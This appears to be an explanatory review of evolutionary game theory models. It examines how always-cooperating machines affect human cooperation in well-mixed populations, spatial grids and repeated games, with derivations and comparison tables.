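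### The threshold in the donation game

Booker and colleagues' preprint gives an equation for the rate of change of x under pairwise comparison, in a large well-mixed population with a share α of machines that always cooperate. The preprint became the journal article *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). For the donation game, the equation can be solved in a few lines.

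Suppose a defector looks at a randomly chosen player. With probability (1 − α)x + α, that player is a cooperator, human or machine. Cooperators earn c less than the defector does, so the defector copies with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βc)). The flow of people into cooperation is therefore

(1 − x) × [(1 − α)x + α] / (1 + exp(βc)).

A cooperator can only learn to defect from another person, since the machines never do it. The chance of looking at a human defector is (1 − α)(1 − x), and the chance of copying one is exp(βc) / (1 + exp(βc)). The flow out of cooperation is

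x × (1 − α)(1 − x) × exp(βc) / (1 + exp(βc)).

Setting the flows equal and cancelling what they share leaves (1 − α)x + α = (1 − α)x × exp(βc), so the population settles at

x = α / [(1 − α)(exp(βc) − 1)].

If the right side comes to 1 or more, the flow into cooperation is larger at every level short of full cooperation, and everyone ends up cooperating. That happens when

α > 1 − exp(−βc).

With c = 1, the threshold is about 0.10 at β = 0.1, 0.63 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5, or 11, 172 and more than 14,000 machines per 100 people. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperate in the long run, as calculated from the model. Without machines, every entry would be zero.

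| Machine share (α) | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 15% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 58% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 3% |

The same machines can look like a great success or a complete failure depending on β alone.

The preprint gives a different simplified threshold, 1 / (1 + exp(βc)). This doesn't follow from its general formula, which reduces to 1 − exp(−βc), and it would wrongly make full cooperation easier as people give more weight to payoffs. The preprint also suggests that a large enough b leads everyone to cooperate, but b cancels out of its equation for the donation game.

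### What simulations add

Si and colleagues simulated a well-mixed population of 500 in which up to half of the players were bots. They used the rescaled donation game, in which cooperating costs r. By default, 90% of the bots always cooperated and the rest always defected. Their main setting used a selection strength of 10, which they call strong imitation. With r = 0.1, however, the product of selection strength and cost is only 1, so this case falls in the middle column of the table.

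At that setting, a large proportion of bots raised cooperation among the people, but the effect broke down quickly as r increased. The balance of flows above, adjusted for the bots that defect, shows the same pattern. If half of the population are bots, it gives about 41% cooperation among people at r = 0.1 and 12% at r = 0.2.

They then fixed r at 0.1 and varied the selection strength. The bots stopped helping at a selection strength of around 100, where its product with r is 10, and beyond that people defected with or without bots. When selection was so weak that people copied almost at random, populations without bots could end up cooperating or defecting by luck. Adding bots made the result more predictable and more cooperative.

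In some runs, people could choose any rate of cooperation from 0 to 100% and could copy a bot that cooperated 90% of the time. Bots were much more effective in these runs. When they made up half of the population, cooperation dominated for r up to about 0.1, but the benefit still disappeared at a selection strength of around 100.

A bargaining game gives a similar result. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* studies a game in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Fair proposers offer half and stingy ones offer a tenth, so stingy proposers earn more if every responder accepts. Human proposers can copy machines that always offer half. With 100 human proposers and β = 0.1, a single machine was enough to make fair offers the norm among the humans. At β = 100, these machines had no effect however many there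 were. Machines that rejected low offers still worked at β = 100 if there were at least 58 of them, because rejections cost stingy proposers money and strong selection then favoured fair offers.

### Whether people copy machines at all

Every result here assumes that people copy a machine as readily as they copy a person who earns the same. If people treat only one machine in ten as a possible example, full cooperation in the donation game requires ten times as many machines per person. At β = 0.1, that is 105 machines per 100 people instead of 11. If people never copy machines, only the payoff effect remains, and everyone ends up defecting. Nakajima and Masuda mention a related model by Mobilia, in which the committed agents cooperate with cooperators and refuse to play with defectors, but nobody copies them. Cooperation no longer always wins in that model, even though the agents favour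 cooperators.

Booker and colleagues allow people to apply a separate β to machines. A small value means that people disregard what machines earn, not that they disregard the machines. They copy about half of the machines they look at, including ones that are doing badly, and the role-model effect is at its strongest. Suppose people compare themselves with one another at β = 5, and machines make up a fifth of the population. Then 0.2% of people end up cooperating if β for machines is also 5, and 13% do if it is 0. When β for machines is 0, two machines per person are enough to make everyone cooperate, however strongly people react to each other's earnings. Zimmaro and colleagues also report more cooperation when people disregard the machines' performance. The effect disappears only if β for machines is large or people refuse to copy machines at all.

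How strongly people copy higher earners is uncertain even when no machines are involved. Masuda cites a finding that people failed to imitate the best performer about 30% of the time. It comes from *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010), which reports an experiment designed to measure the rule people use. That figure converts loosely to a value of about 0.85 for β times the payoff difference, which would put the threshold for full cooperation at a machine share of 57%.

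Other early figures are weaker evidence of imitation than they seem. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (2010), more than 70% of choices in a prisoner's dilemma on a grid matched those of the best-earning neighbour, but players had only two choices, so many of the matches could be luck. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) found a match of about 75%, but defection nearly always earned the most, as the paper notes, so players who defected for any reason looked like imitators.

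*Do people imitate when making decisions?* (Grujić and Lenaerts, 2020) reports a cleaner test, in which 144 people played 50 rounds on small grids with four neighbours each. Eighty could see what their neighbours earned, and 64 saw only what their neighbours did. Cooperation fell from about half to about 30% within roughly ten rounds in both groups. But the people who could see earnings were more likely to switch when a neighbour earned more, and each extra point of difference raised their odds of switching by about 7%, compared with 3% for those who couldn't see earnings.

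Cooperating with four neighbours cost 4 points a round in that experiment. If we read the 7% as a selection strength, β times the cost is about 0.26 and the threshold machine share is 23%. This estimate is crude, because some of the switching was surely not imitation, and Grujić and Lenaerts allow that seeing a richer neighbour may have provoked an emotional response. But both estimates are well below the β = 5 at which the machines are useless. They suggest the role-model effect could matter if people copied machines as readily as they copy people, though it would take a lot of machines.

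Pure imitation also doesn't fully explain what people do. In the experiment, cooperation levelled off at around 30% without machines, whereas it falls to zero in a model where people only copy higher earners. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that up to 38% of strategy changes cannot be explained by imitation alone.

Harrell and Traeger (2025) ran two experiments with 4,171 participants, reported in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, and found that people's dealings with a bot carried over into their later dealings with humans. This is some evidence that a machine's conduct can affect how people treat one another. But those participants had dealt with the bot themselves, whereas people in the models copy machines after comparing earnings with them, possibly without reacting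 to how any machine treated them.

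## Why machine cooperators can break up clusters of human cooperators

When everyone can meet everyone, cooperators and defectors meet machines equally often. But most people deal mainly with a small circle of others, so many models place players on a grid or network where they play with and copy only their neighbours. In these models, cooperators can survive the prisoner's dilemma by forming clusters, even without machines. Machines that cooperate with everyone can break up these clusters, and then fewer people cooperate than would without the machines.

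### How clusters protect cooperators

In 1992 Nowak and May put players on a grid and had each copy its highest-earning neighbour. According to *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026), clusters of cooperators could survive against defectors, and the final share of cooperators fell in steps as T rose.

Clusters form because copying is local. A player who starts cooperating has usually copied a neighbour who cooperates, so cooperators end up next to one another. Wang, Li and Szolnoki (2026), in *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity*, give a formula for this on networks where everyone has k neighbours, no two neighbours of a player are neighbours of each other, and selection is weak. If a fraction x of players cooperate, the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates is

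(k − 2)x / (k − 1) + 1 / (k − 1).

When each player has four neighbours and 10% of players cooperate, a cooperator has on average 1.6 cooperating neighbours (40%), while a defector has 0.27 (about 7%). In a well-mixed population, both would meet cooperators equally often.

Whether this is enough depends on how players copy. Under "death-birth" updating, a player gives up their strategy and the neighbours compete to pass on theirs, with better chances for those who earn more. Cooperation can then be stable in a donation game if b/c is greater than k, the number of neighbours. Under pairwise comparison with weak selection, cooperators lose out however large b is. Take a cooperator and a defector who are neighbours, again with four neighbours each and 10% cooperating. On average, 1.2 of the cooperator's three other neighbours cooperate. Only 0.2 of the defector's other neighbours do, but the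 defector also gets help from the cooperator, which brings the total to 1.2. Both receive the same help, but the cooperator also loses c for each neighbour they help.

Stronger selection lets clusters become compact and makes them last. Cooperators at the edge of a compact cluster have more cooperating neighbours than this average. Wang and colleagues show the effect of stronger selection on a 100 by 100 grid with death-birth updating and T = 1.7. At β = 0.01 one strategy soon takes over the grid, mostly by chance, while at β = 0.1 cooperators and defectors persist side by side in shifting patches.

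### What scattered machines do at the edge of a cluster

Suppose cooperators fill one half of a grid and defectors the other, with a straight front between them. Each player plays the rescaled donation game with its eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and adds up the payoffs. The payoffs in each game are R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + r and S = −r.

A cooperator at the front has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and earns 5 − 3r. A defector at the front has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3(1 + r). The cooperator earns 2 − 6r more, which is 1.4 when r is 0.1. With strong selection, defectors at the front almost always copy the cooperators beside them, so the cluster grows.

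Now suppose that each player outside the cluster is a machine with probability α. A machine that takes a defector's place gives a neighbouring defector T instead of P, a gain of 1 + r. It gives a neighbouring cooperator R instead of S, which is also a gain of 1 + r. But a defector at the front has five neighbours outside the cluster and a cooperator has only three, so the defector collects more of these gains. The cooperator's average lead becomes

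2 − 6r − 2α(1 + r).

With r = 0.1, the lead falls from 1.4 to 0.3 as the machine share rises from 0 to 0.5. This does not happen in the well-mixed donation game, because the machines there give cooperators and defectors the same amount.

The formula slightly overstates the cooperators' lead. Players compare themselves with a neighbour, and when a cooperator's neighbour is a defector, that defector fills one of the three places outside the cluster, so machines can fill only the other two. The cooperator's lead over that defector is 2 − 6r − 3α(1 + r). At r = 0.1 it vanishes when the machine share reaches about 42%, and at 50% the defector is 0.25 ahead.

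This front is an illustration, not a prediction. Real clusters have corners, where a cooperator has only three cooperating neighbours and earns 3 − 5r, less than the 3 + 3r earned by a defector on the adjoining side. Clusters therefore wear away at lower values of r than the straight front suggests, even without machines.

Defectors who copy the machines could make up for the damage, but not when selection is strong. A machine earns 8r less than a defector with the same neighbours. If r = 0.1, the defector copies the machine in about one in 3,000 comparisons when the selection strength β is 10, and in 48% of comparisons when β is 0.1.

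### What happens in simulations

Matsuzawa, Tanimoto and Fukuda reported this harm in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma games with zealous cooperators* (2016), and Sharma and colleagues, including Tanimoto, later summarised it. In grid simulations, defectors typically overrun most of the cooperators at first, leaving only a few clusters, which then expand. Committed cooperators make it harder for clusters to form and slow the expansion of those that do form.

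*Effects of stubborn players and noise on the evolution of cooperation* (Zhang, 2022) examines the second stage more closely. Each player on a 100 by 100 grid had four neighbours and nearly always copied its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour had earned more than it had. R was 1, and P and S were 0. Zhang scattered up to a few hundred stubborn players among the 10,000, some always cooperating and others always defecting, and measured cooperation only among the rest.

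Stubborn cooperators reduced cooperation more than stubborn defectors did. At T = 1.3, stubborn defectors alone did not change the final level of cooperation, but stubborn cooperators lowered it substantially. At T = 1.4, enough stubborn cooperators stopped the clusters from expanding, whether or not stubborn defectors were present. At high values of T, a mix of the two that made up less than a tenth of the population eliminated cooperation among everyone else. Below about T = 1.25, stubborn players of either kind made little difference.

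Zhang's snapshots of the grid suggest why. Ordinary defectors gathered around each stubborn cooperator and exploited it, and the group formed a wall that the clusters could not cross. A stubborn defector blocks only its own square, so a cluster can grow around it. The payoffs fit this account. At T = 1.3, a defector whose only cooperating neighbour is at the corner of a cluster earns 1.3. The cooperator at the corner has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, so the defector switches. If the defector also has a stubborn cooperator as a neighbour, it earns 2.6 and keeps defecting. A cooperator on a straight side earns 3 and could still cause that defector to switch, so the wall mostly holds against corners and ragged edges.

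The harm in Zhang's model depended on the stubborn players never changing strategy. When they followed the ordinary copying rule on about 1% of their turns, cooperation returned to roughly its level without them, because stubborn cooperators outside the clusters gradually became defectors and the defectors around them could no longer exploit them. In Masuda's well-mixed model, by contrast, letting zealots waver on 10% of their updates had little effect.

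Si and colleagues ran a much larger test on a grid of 100,000 players, each with eight neighbours, and placed the machines at random. They used the same selection strength (β = 10) and mix of machines (nine in ten always cooperated) as in the well-mixed simulations. They let the population settle over 10,000 rounds of updating and averaged the results of 100 runs.

Without machines, clustering alone sustained cooperation when r was below about 0.13, meaning the benefit was at least 8.7 times the cost. In that range, adding machines reduced cooperation among people. Above it, machines raised cooperation slightly, but it stayed under 10% even when machines made up half of the population.

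The harm appeared only when the selection strength β was about 1 or higher. With weaker selection, the machines increased cooperation on the grid, as they do in well-mixed populations.

### Why machines that sometimes defect did better

Si and colleagues also ran the grid simulations with machines set to 90% cooperation and people free to choose any rate. In one version, a player who chose 90% gave nine tenths of the full help in every game, and the machines suppressed cooperation as before. In another, the player had a 90% chance of cooperating fully in each game and otherwise defected. The machines then raised cooperation at every value of r they tried, up to 0.2, and more machines raised it further.

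The difference comes from the rare occasions when a machine defects. A machine surrounded by cooperators earns a lot in such a round, so its neighbours want to copy it. In Si and colleagues' example, a person with a 40% chance of cooperating has two neighbours. One is a machine that has just defected and collected T, or 1 + r, from each of three neighbours. The other is a person who always defects and has four machines nearby. If only two of those four cooperated, the machine has earned more, and the person copies it and starts cooperating 90% of the time. If all four cooperated, the constant defector has earned more, and the person stops cooperating. Over time the population splits into people who behave like the machines and people who always defect.

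Si and colleagues' result depends on the doubtful assumption that a person who sees a machine neighbour do well by defecting will copy its habit of cooperating 90% of the time. Someone who could see only what the machine did in that round would learn to defect. The result is therefore better evidence of what happens when people copy a neighbour's general disposition than of whether occasional defection makes a machine a better influence.

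### Why other studies found that machines help on networks

Guo and colleagues also used β = 10 and reached the opposite result. They simulated 10,000 players with an average of four neighbours each, and almost half were machines (α was about 0.49). They used a grid, a random network and a scale-free network, in which a few players called hubs have a very large number of neighbours. In the prisoner's dilemma, machines raised cooperation among people on all three, and raised it further when the machines cooperated more often.

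Booker and colleagues found no harm either. On their grid, and on scale-free networks of 1,000 players, machines that always cooperate produced high levels of cooperation at β = 0.1 but barely kept people from all defecting at β = 5.

The most likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues' and Booker and colleagues' studies had no clusters for the machines to break up. In Si and colleagues' simulations, clusters failed once a player could gain more than about 0.13 per game by defecting. The gain is 0.2 to 0.3 in Guo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma and 1 in Booker and colleagues'. With Booker and colleagues' payoffs (b = 2 and c = 1), even a cooperator with four neighbours on a straight boundary between cooperators and defectors earns only 2, the same as the defector across from it. Because their grid and scale-free results were similar, Booker and colleagues suggested that network structure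 might not affect the outcome. But with payoffs this unfavourable to cooperators, they couldn't have detected damage to clusters.

Sharma and colleagues' game with an option to leave is a useful check because cooperation survives on a grid without machines. At β = 10, adding machines that always cooperate could lower cooperation on the grid, although it raised cooperation in a well-mixed population at the same β. The table compares the studies, all of which set R to 1 and add up payoffs over a player's neighbours.

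| Study | Neighbours | Gain from defecting, per game | β | People's cooperation without machines | Effect of cooperating machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 8 | under 0.13 | 10 | survives in clusters | falls |
| Si and colleagues | 8 | 0.13 to 0.2 | 10 | dies out | rises, but stays under 10% |
| Guo and colleagues | 4 on average | 0.2 to 0.3 | 10 | probably dies out on the grid | rises |
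| Booker and colleagues | 4 on average | 1 | 0.1 to 5 | dies out | rises a lot at 0.1, slightly at 5 |
| Sharma and colleagues, with an option to leave | 4 | 0.5 | 10 | survives alongside defectors and leavers | can fall |

The copying rule seems to matter less, since the harm appears both under pairwise comparison and under Zhang's rule of copying the richest neighbour.

On scale-free networks, the position of the machines matters more than their number. Ten machines placed at random among Guo and colleagues' 10,000 players had almost no effect, but ten placed on the best-connected hubs raised cooperation considerably in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Hubs have a strong influence because their payoffs add up over many games. With Guo and colleagues' payoffs, a cooperating machine with 100 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, earns 40 in total. A defector with four neighbours can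 earn at most 5.2, so even people who care only about payoffs will copy the machine. The advantage would disappear if people compared average payoffs per game, because the machine would then earn 0.4 and a defector with the same mix of partners 0.65.

Hubs also change the result in the snowdrift game. Randomly placed machines lowered cooperation on every network. On the grid, as in the well-mixed case, machines that cooperated more often lowered it more, but on the random and scale-free networks they lowered it less. When Guo and colleagues moved the machines to the least connected nodes of the scale-free network, defecting machines promoted cooperation again.

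Cooperative bots can also avoid this problem by moving. *Enhancing social cohesion with cooperative bots in societies of greedy, mobile individuals* (Shi, He, Shen and Tanimoto, 2024) models players who move around a grid in search of better neighbours. Cooperative bots that wandered at random helped people to gather and cooperate by breaking up arrangements in which nobody had any reason to move and by helping to separate defectors from the rest. The same defectors also cannot exploit a bot for long if it keeps moving, whereas they can keep exploiting the fixed cooperators in Zhang's model.

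Cooperators can also benefit from meeting one another more often, even if they don't live side by side. Majhi modelled this in *Cooperation driven by alike interactions in presence of social viscosity*. Anyone could meet anyone, but players were more likely to meet others who made the same choice. The American Institute of Physics reported that zealous cooperators raised cooperation among ordinary players in these simulations, while zealous defectors lowered it.

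Always-cooperating machines do no damage to cooperation when a fixed rule matches players with others of the same strategy. In the donation game, suppose a player meets someone with the same strategy with probability a, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. A cooperator's chance of meeting a cooperator is then higher than a defector's by a, so cooperators earn more overall if ab is greater than c, however many machines there are. Machines count as cooperators, so the matching rule directs most of their help to people who cooperate. On a grid, however, the pattern of who meets whom comes from copying, and machines that stay in random places disrupt it.

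### Machines that stay out of the game

Machines can help clusters of human cooperators without cooperating. In Sharma and colleagues' game, players can opt out for a small guaranteed payoff. Machines that always opted out didn't help in a well-mixed population, but on a grid with strong selection they raised cooperation at every value of r.

Without machines, the three strategies replace one another in a cycle across the grid. Defectors displace cooperators. Players who opt out displace defectors, who have nobody left to exploit. Cooperators displace players who opt out, because two cooperating neighbours earn more than the guaranteed payoff. Machines that always opt out put defectors at a disadvantage in this cycle, because a defector gets no more from them than anybody else does.

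Sharma and colleagues followed the process at r = 0.5. With a machine share of 0.1, the chase continued with fewer defectors, and compact clusters of cooperators surrounded the machines. At 0.4, defectors died out, and cooperators then spread into the space held by the players who had opted out, except for a few whom machines had hemmed in. At 0.5, defectors also died out, but there was less cooperation than at 0.4 because machines hemmed in many of the clusters.

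A standard result about random grids may explain why the best share lies near 0.4. If squares are blocked at random on a large grid where each has four neighbours, the open squares stay connected across the grid until about 41% are blocked. Beyond that, they break up into islands. Cooperators cannot spread between islands, so an island that loses its cooperators early never gets them back. With weak selection, people mostly copied the machines and opted out instead.

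Other bots influence the game without playing it. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* models bots that raise or lower the payoffs of the players around them, whether those players cooperate or defect. In well-mixed populations, everyone still ended up defecting. On networks, the bots increased cooperation without favouring anyone, because their effect varied with a player's position, and cooperators and defectors held different positions. Increasing cooperation took fewer bots when they lowered payoffs than when they raised them, but as their numbers grew, cooperation persisted while total payoffs fell.

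### Whether people form clusters at all

Breaking up clusters matters only if people form clusters that protect cooperators, and experiments give mixed evidence that they do. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* compared people who played a prisoner's dilemma on a grid with people who played without a grid. The two groups cooperated about equally and changed their choices in similar ways. The paper also cites an online experiment by Suri and Watts, in which the shape of the network had no significant effect on cooperation, and notes that much larger experiments showed a similar pattern over time.

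Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, likewise write that people on fixed networks do not necessarily cooperate more. In their account, networks support cooperation in some experiments but not others, depending on the ratio of benefit to cost and on how many neighbours each player has. The harm that Si and colleagues found could therefore occur, but only where the benefit of cooperation is high relative to its cost and people have few neighbours.

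Ezaki and Masuda reproduce this pattern with players who repeat choices that earned high payoffs and drop those that earned low ones, without copying anyone. A machine that always cooperates would influence such players differently. Its neighbour gets a high payoff after either choice, so the machine would encourage a cooperator to keep cooperating and a defector to keep defecting.

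## How unconditional cooperators weaken reciprocity in repeated games

Players in the models so far do not remember one another. If the same two players keep meeting, each can make help depend on how the other behaved last time. Cooperation can then survive in a prisoner's dilemma even if cooperators do not cluster and nobody copies a machine, but only while enough players withhold help from defectors. Machines that always cooperate help defectors too. In a well-mixed donation game, these machines increase the defectors' advantage if players meet repeatedly but leave it unchanged if players meet only once.

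### How tit-for-tat keeps defectors out

Suppose that after each round two players meet again with probability δ. They then play 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is ten if δ = 0.9. The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would defect in it because neither could retaliate afterward (García and van Veelen, 2018, *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*). They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

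In such games, a tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The strategy became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran from 1978. According to *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007), it beat 13 other entries in the first tournament and 62 in the second, although entrants to the second knew what had won the first and tried to design something better.

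The table gives the expected total that the player on the left earns over a whole relationship, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9.

| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Always cooperates | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Always defects | 3 | 30 | 0 |

A lone defector among tit-for-tat players gets 3 from each partner, all of it in the first round, while the tit-for-tat players earn 20 from one another. Tit-for-tat can resist defectors whenever δ is greater than c/b, which is one-third here.

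### How many unconditional cooperators let a defector in

The first two rows of the table differ only in the last column. When nobody defects, a tit-for-tat player and an unconditional cooperator make the same moves and earn the same amount, so copying higher earners favours neither, and their numbers change only by chance. The identical moves also make it hard for researchers to tell the two strategies apart. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was so high when people could chat with an AI partner that fewer than one round in six helped to distinguish conditional from unconditional cooperation.

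Let u be the fraction of the population that cooperates unconditionally, while the rest play tit-for-tat. A newcomer who always defects earns 30 from the first group and 3 from the second. Everyone else earns 20, so defecting pays if

30u + 3(1 − u) > 20,

or u > 17/27, about 0.63. The same steps with general payoffs give

u > 1 − c/(δb).

Imhof and colleagues mention "a certain threshold" above which defectors can invade. In the donation game, that threshold is u = 1 − c/(δb), where u is the share of unconditional cooperators. Defectors' average advantage per round is c − δb(1 − u), because a defector saves c in every round but loses b in every later round with a partner who retaliates. If everyone cooperates unconditionally, the advantage is c, as in the one-shot game.

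The threshold rises with the length of the relationship and the value of the help. With b = 3, it is 0.33 for relationships that last two rounds on average, 0.56 for four and 0.63 for ten, and it never exceeds 0.67. With b = 10 and ten rounds, it is 0.89. Defectors cannot invade when the share of unconditional cooperators is below the threshold. For example, with b = 3, ten rounds and u = 0.3, a defector earns 11.1 per relationship, while everyone else earns 20.

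### From Axelrod's tournaments to indirect invasion

Axelrod argued that reciprocal cooperation is likely to evolve wherever the same individuals keep meeting. He based this partly on the claim that strategies like tit-for-tat are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population using one does strictly better than any rare newcomer. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy without randomness can be stable in this sense. Tit-for-tat is not, because unconditional cooperators do equally well in a population that uses it. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* later qualified this result. If players sometimes make mistakes, a strategy can be stable provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves.

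In the early 1990s, Nowak and Sigmund simulated competition among large sets of strategies. Tit-for-tat helped cooperation get started among defectors, but more forgiving strategies then replaced it. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that a single tit-for-tat player takes over a population of 100 defectors with probability 0.013, slightly above the 0.01 expected by chance.

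Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found that finite populations with three strategies cycled from defectors to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperators and back to defectors. García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, showed that adding cleverer strategies cannot prevent this. If the game is likely enough to continue, any strategy that a population has settled on is open to what they call an indirect invasion, in which a second strategy spreads by drift, unopposed by selection, and gives a third one an advantage. In their 2018 simulations, with populations of 512 and 1,024 and strategies of unlimited complexity, cooperation still rose and collapsed repeatedly. The payoffs were those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 1 in every outcome, and the continuation probability δ was 0.75.

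Many models show this cycle, but they disagree about how much of the time the population cooperates. In the 2005 model, the long-run average population could consist entirely of tit-for-tat players. The 2007 model by the same three researchers let players make errors. With only defectors and tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat won in large populations, but when unconditional cooperators were added, the population almost always defected. This is because, as the population grows, the chance that one tit-for-tat player converts a population of defectors shrinks exponentially, but the chance that one unconditional cooperator takes over a tit-for-tat population does not.

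Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, give tit-for-tat a small cost because remembering and interpreting a partner's last move takes effort. Defection then takes over in an infinite population without mutation. If even one strategy can mutate into one other, the population can instead cycle indefinitely with substantial cooperation. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object that two of the three strategies in these models are cooperative, which biases the result. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, cooperation fell modestly.

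### What changes when the unconditional cooperators are machines

In these models, defectors drive out the unconditional cooperators. Cooperation can then recover, because defectors run out of players to exploit and tit-for-tat players can outperform them. Machines that never change their strategy stay in place, so defectors can keep exploiting them. The published models of the cycle don't include such machines, so the figures below are calculated from the payoff table, not simulated.

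If 40% of the population are machines that always cooperate and every person plays tit-for-tat, defecting doesn't pay, because a defector earns 13.8 per relationship and a cooperator earns 20. Defecting pays once unconditional cooperators exceed 63% of the population. With the machines at 40%, reaching that threshold takes another 23 percentage points, or 38% of the people. If the machines played tit-for-tat instead, defecting wouldn't pay even if every person cooperated unconditionally, because unconditional cooperators would be only 60% of the population.

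Machines affect recovery even more. Without them, tit-for-tat players earn more than defectors once they make up about 6% of the population. When machines that always cooperate make up 40% of the population, that threshold rises to 43% of people. In the table, the "opening" columns give the percentage of people who must cooperate unconditionally, with the rest playing tit-for-tat, before defecting earns more than cooperating. The "recovery" columns give the percentage who must play tit-for-tat, with the rest defecting, before tit-for-tat earns more than defecting.

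| Machine share (α) | Opening, machines always cooperate | Recovery, machines always cooperate | Opening, machines play tit-for-tat | Recovery, machines play tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 6% | 63% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 12% | 70% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 19% | 79% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 38% | 43% | never | 0% |
| 0.6 | 7% | 89% | never | 0% |

In the last column, even the first person to switch to tit-for-tat among defectors gains by it. Always-cooperating machines make defecting the better choice when their share is above 0.63, even if every person plays tit-for-tat.

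This collapse leaves people worse off, unlike the shift to defection in the one-shot donation game, where people would have defected anyway. When 40% of players are always-cooperating machines and every person defects, people average 1.2 per round, compared with the 2 they would earn if they had kept cooperating.

When people copy machines, the role-model effect raises cooperation in the one-shot game but makes matters worse in repeated games. Under pairwise comparison, a player copies someone with equal earnings half the time. People who cooperate unconditionally can return to tit-for-tat by copying another person, but machines never change strategy, so the random drift becomes a steady flow towards unconditional cooperation. If 40% of the population are machines and every person starts with tit-for-tat, the population passes the threshold after about two and a half comparisons per person.

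That calculation assumes that people copy a machine's rule. But they would see the machine cooperate with someone who cooperates, as tit-for-tat also does, and this would not teach them to stop retaliating. To learn that, they would have to see the machine forgive a defector, or be told that it does. People may also stop reciprocating with machines without copying anyone. In *Playing Against the Machine*, people who could communicate reciprocated with human partners but cooperated unconditionally with the AI. Such people might still retaliate against one another, in which case they would not add to u in human relationships.

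### How much forgiveness reciprocity can bear

Strict tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. In a very long relationship, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the mistakes are, and earn (b − c)/2 per round instead of b − c. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, found that even tiny amounts of noise ruin tit-for-tat, and that some unconditional generosity repairs it without inviting exploitation. Over ten rounds, the loss is much smaller if mistakes are rare, because most pairs never make one.

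Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and forgives a defection with some probability g. Consider a player deciding whether to defect on such a partner once. Defecting saves c now, and with probability 1 − g it costs b in the next round, if there is one. Defecting therefore pays if c > δb(1 − g), or

g > 1 − c/(δb).

In a very long relationship, the limit on g is 1 − c/b, or two-thirds when b = 3 and c = 1. A player who always cooperates has g = 1, which is over the limit whenever c is positive.

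Calculations in a 2007 paper by Imhof and colleagues provide a test of this limit, although they were made for another purpose. The paper calculates how often each of five strategies would prevail in a population of 10,000 with rare mutations. With b = 2 and c = 1, the limit is one-half. Generous tit-for-tat would prevail 67% of the time if it forgave a tenth of defections and 49% of the time if it forgave a third. If it forgave half, it would prevail 6% of the time, and constant defection would prevail 89% of the time.

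The limit on g is the same expression as the threshold for u, because a defector cares only about how often partners go on cooperating afterwards. It makes no difference to the defector whether 63% of partners always forgive or all partners forgive 63% of the time. The limit therefore applies to the average forgiveness rate across machines and people. With δ = 0.9 and no machines, people can forgive up to 63% of defections before defecting pays. If 40% of the population are machines that always forgive, people can forgive at most 38%. If those machines forgave only half of defections, people could forgive up to 72%, more than they could without machines.

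If people sometimes forgive defections, the population can also include more always-cooperating machines before defecting becomes the better strategy. When relationships are very long, mistakes are rare, b = 3 and c = 1, people who play strict tit-for-tat earn so little from one another that defecting earns more than tit-for-tat once these machines exceed half of the population. If people forgive a tenth of defections, the threshold rises to 63%.

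### Players who find out whom they can exploit

The threshold for u applies to players who defect against everyone, but in a repeated game a defector can find out who retaliates. Suppose a player defects in the first round and cooperates in the second, then cooperates from then on if the partner retaliated and always defects otherwise. With the payoffs above, this player earns 18.3 from a tit-for-tat partner and 29.1 from an unconditional cooperator, so the strategy beats earning 20 from everyone once u exceeds 16%. It therefore takes far fewer always-cooperating machines to make this strategy worthwhile than to make defecting against everyone worthwhile.

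Probing need not destroy cooperation between people, however. When two probers meet, each concludes that the other is a pushover and both end up defecting, so probing does worse as it spreads. If 40% of the population are machines that always cooperate, and people choose only between probing and tit-for-tat, about 30% of people end up probing. People then average 19.6 per relationship, nearly as much as before, and most of the probers' gains come from the machines.

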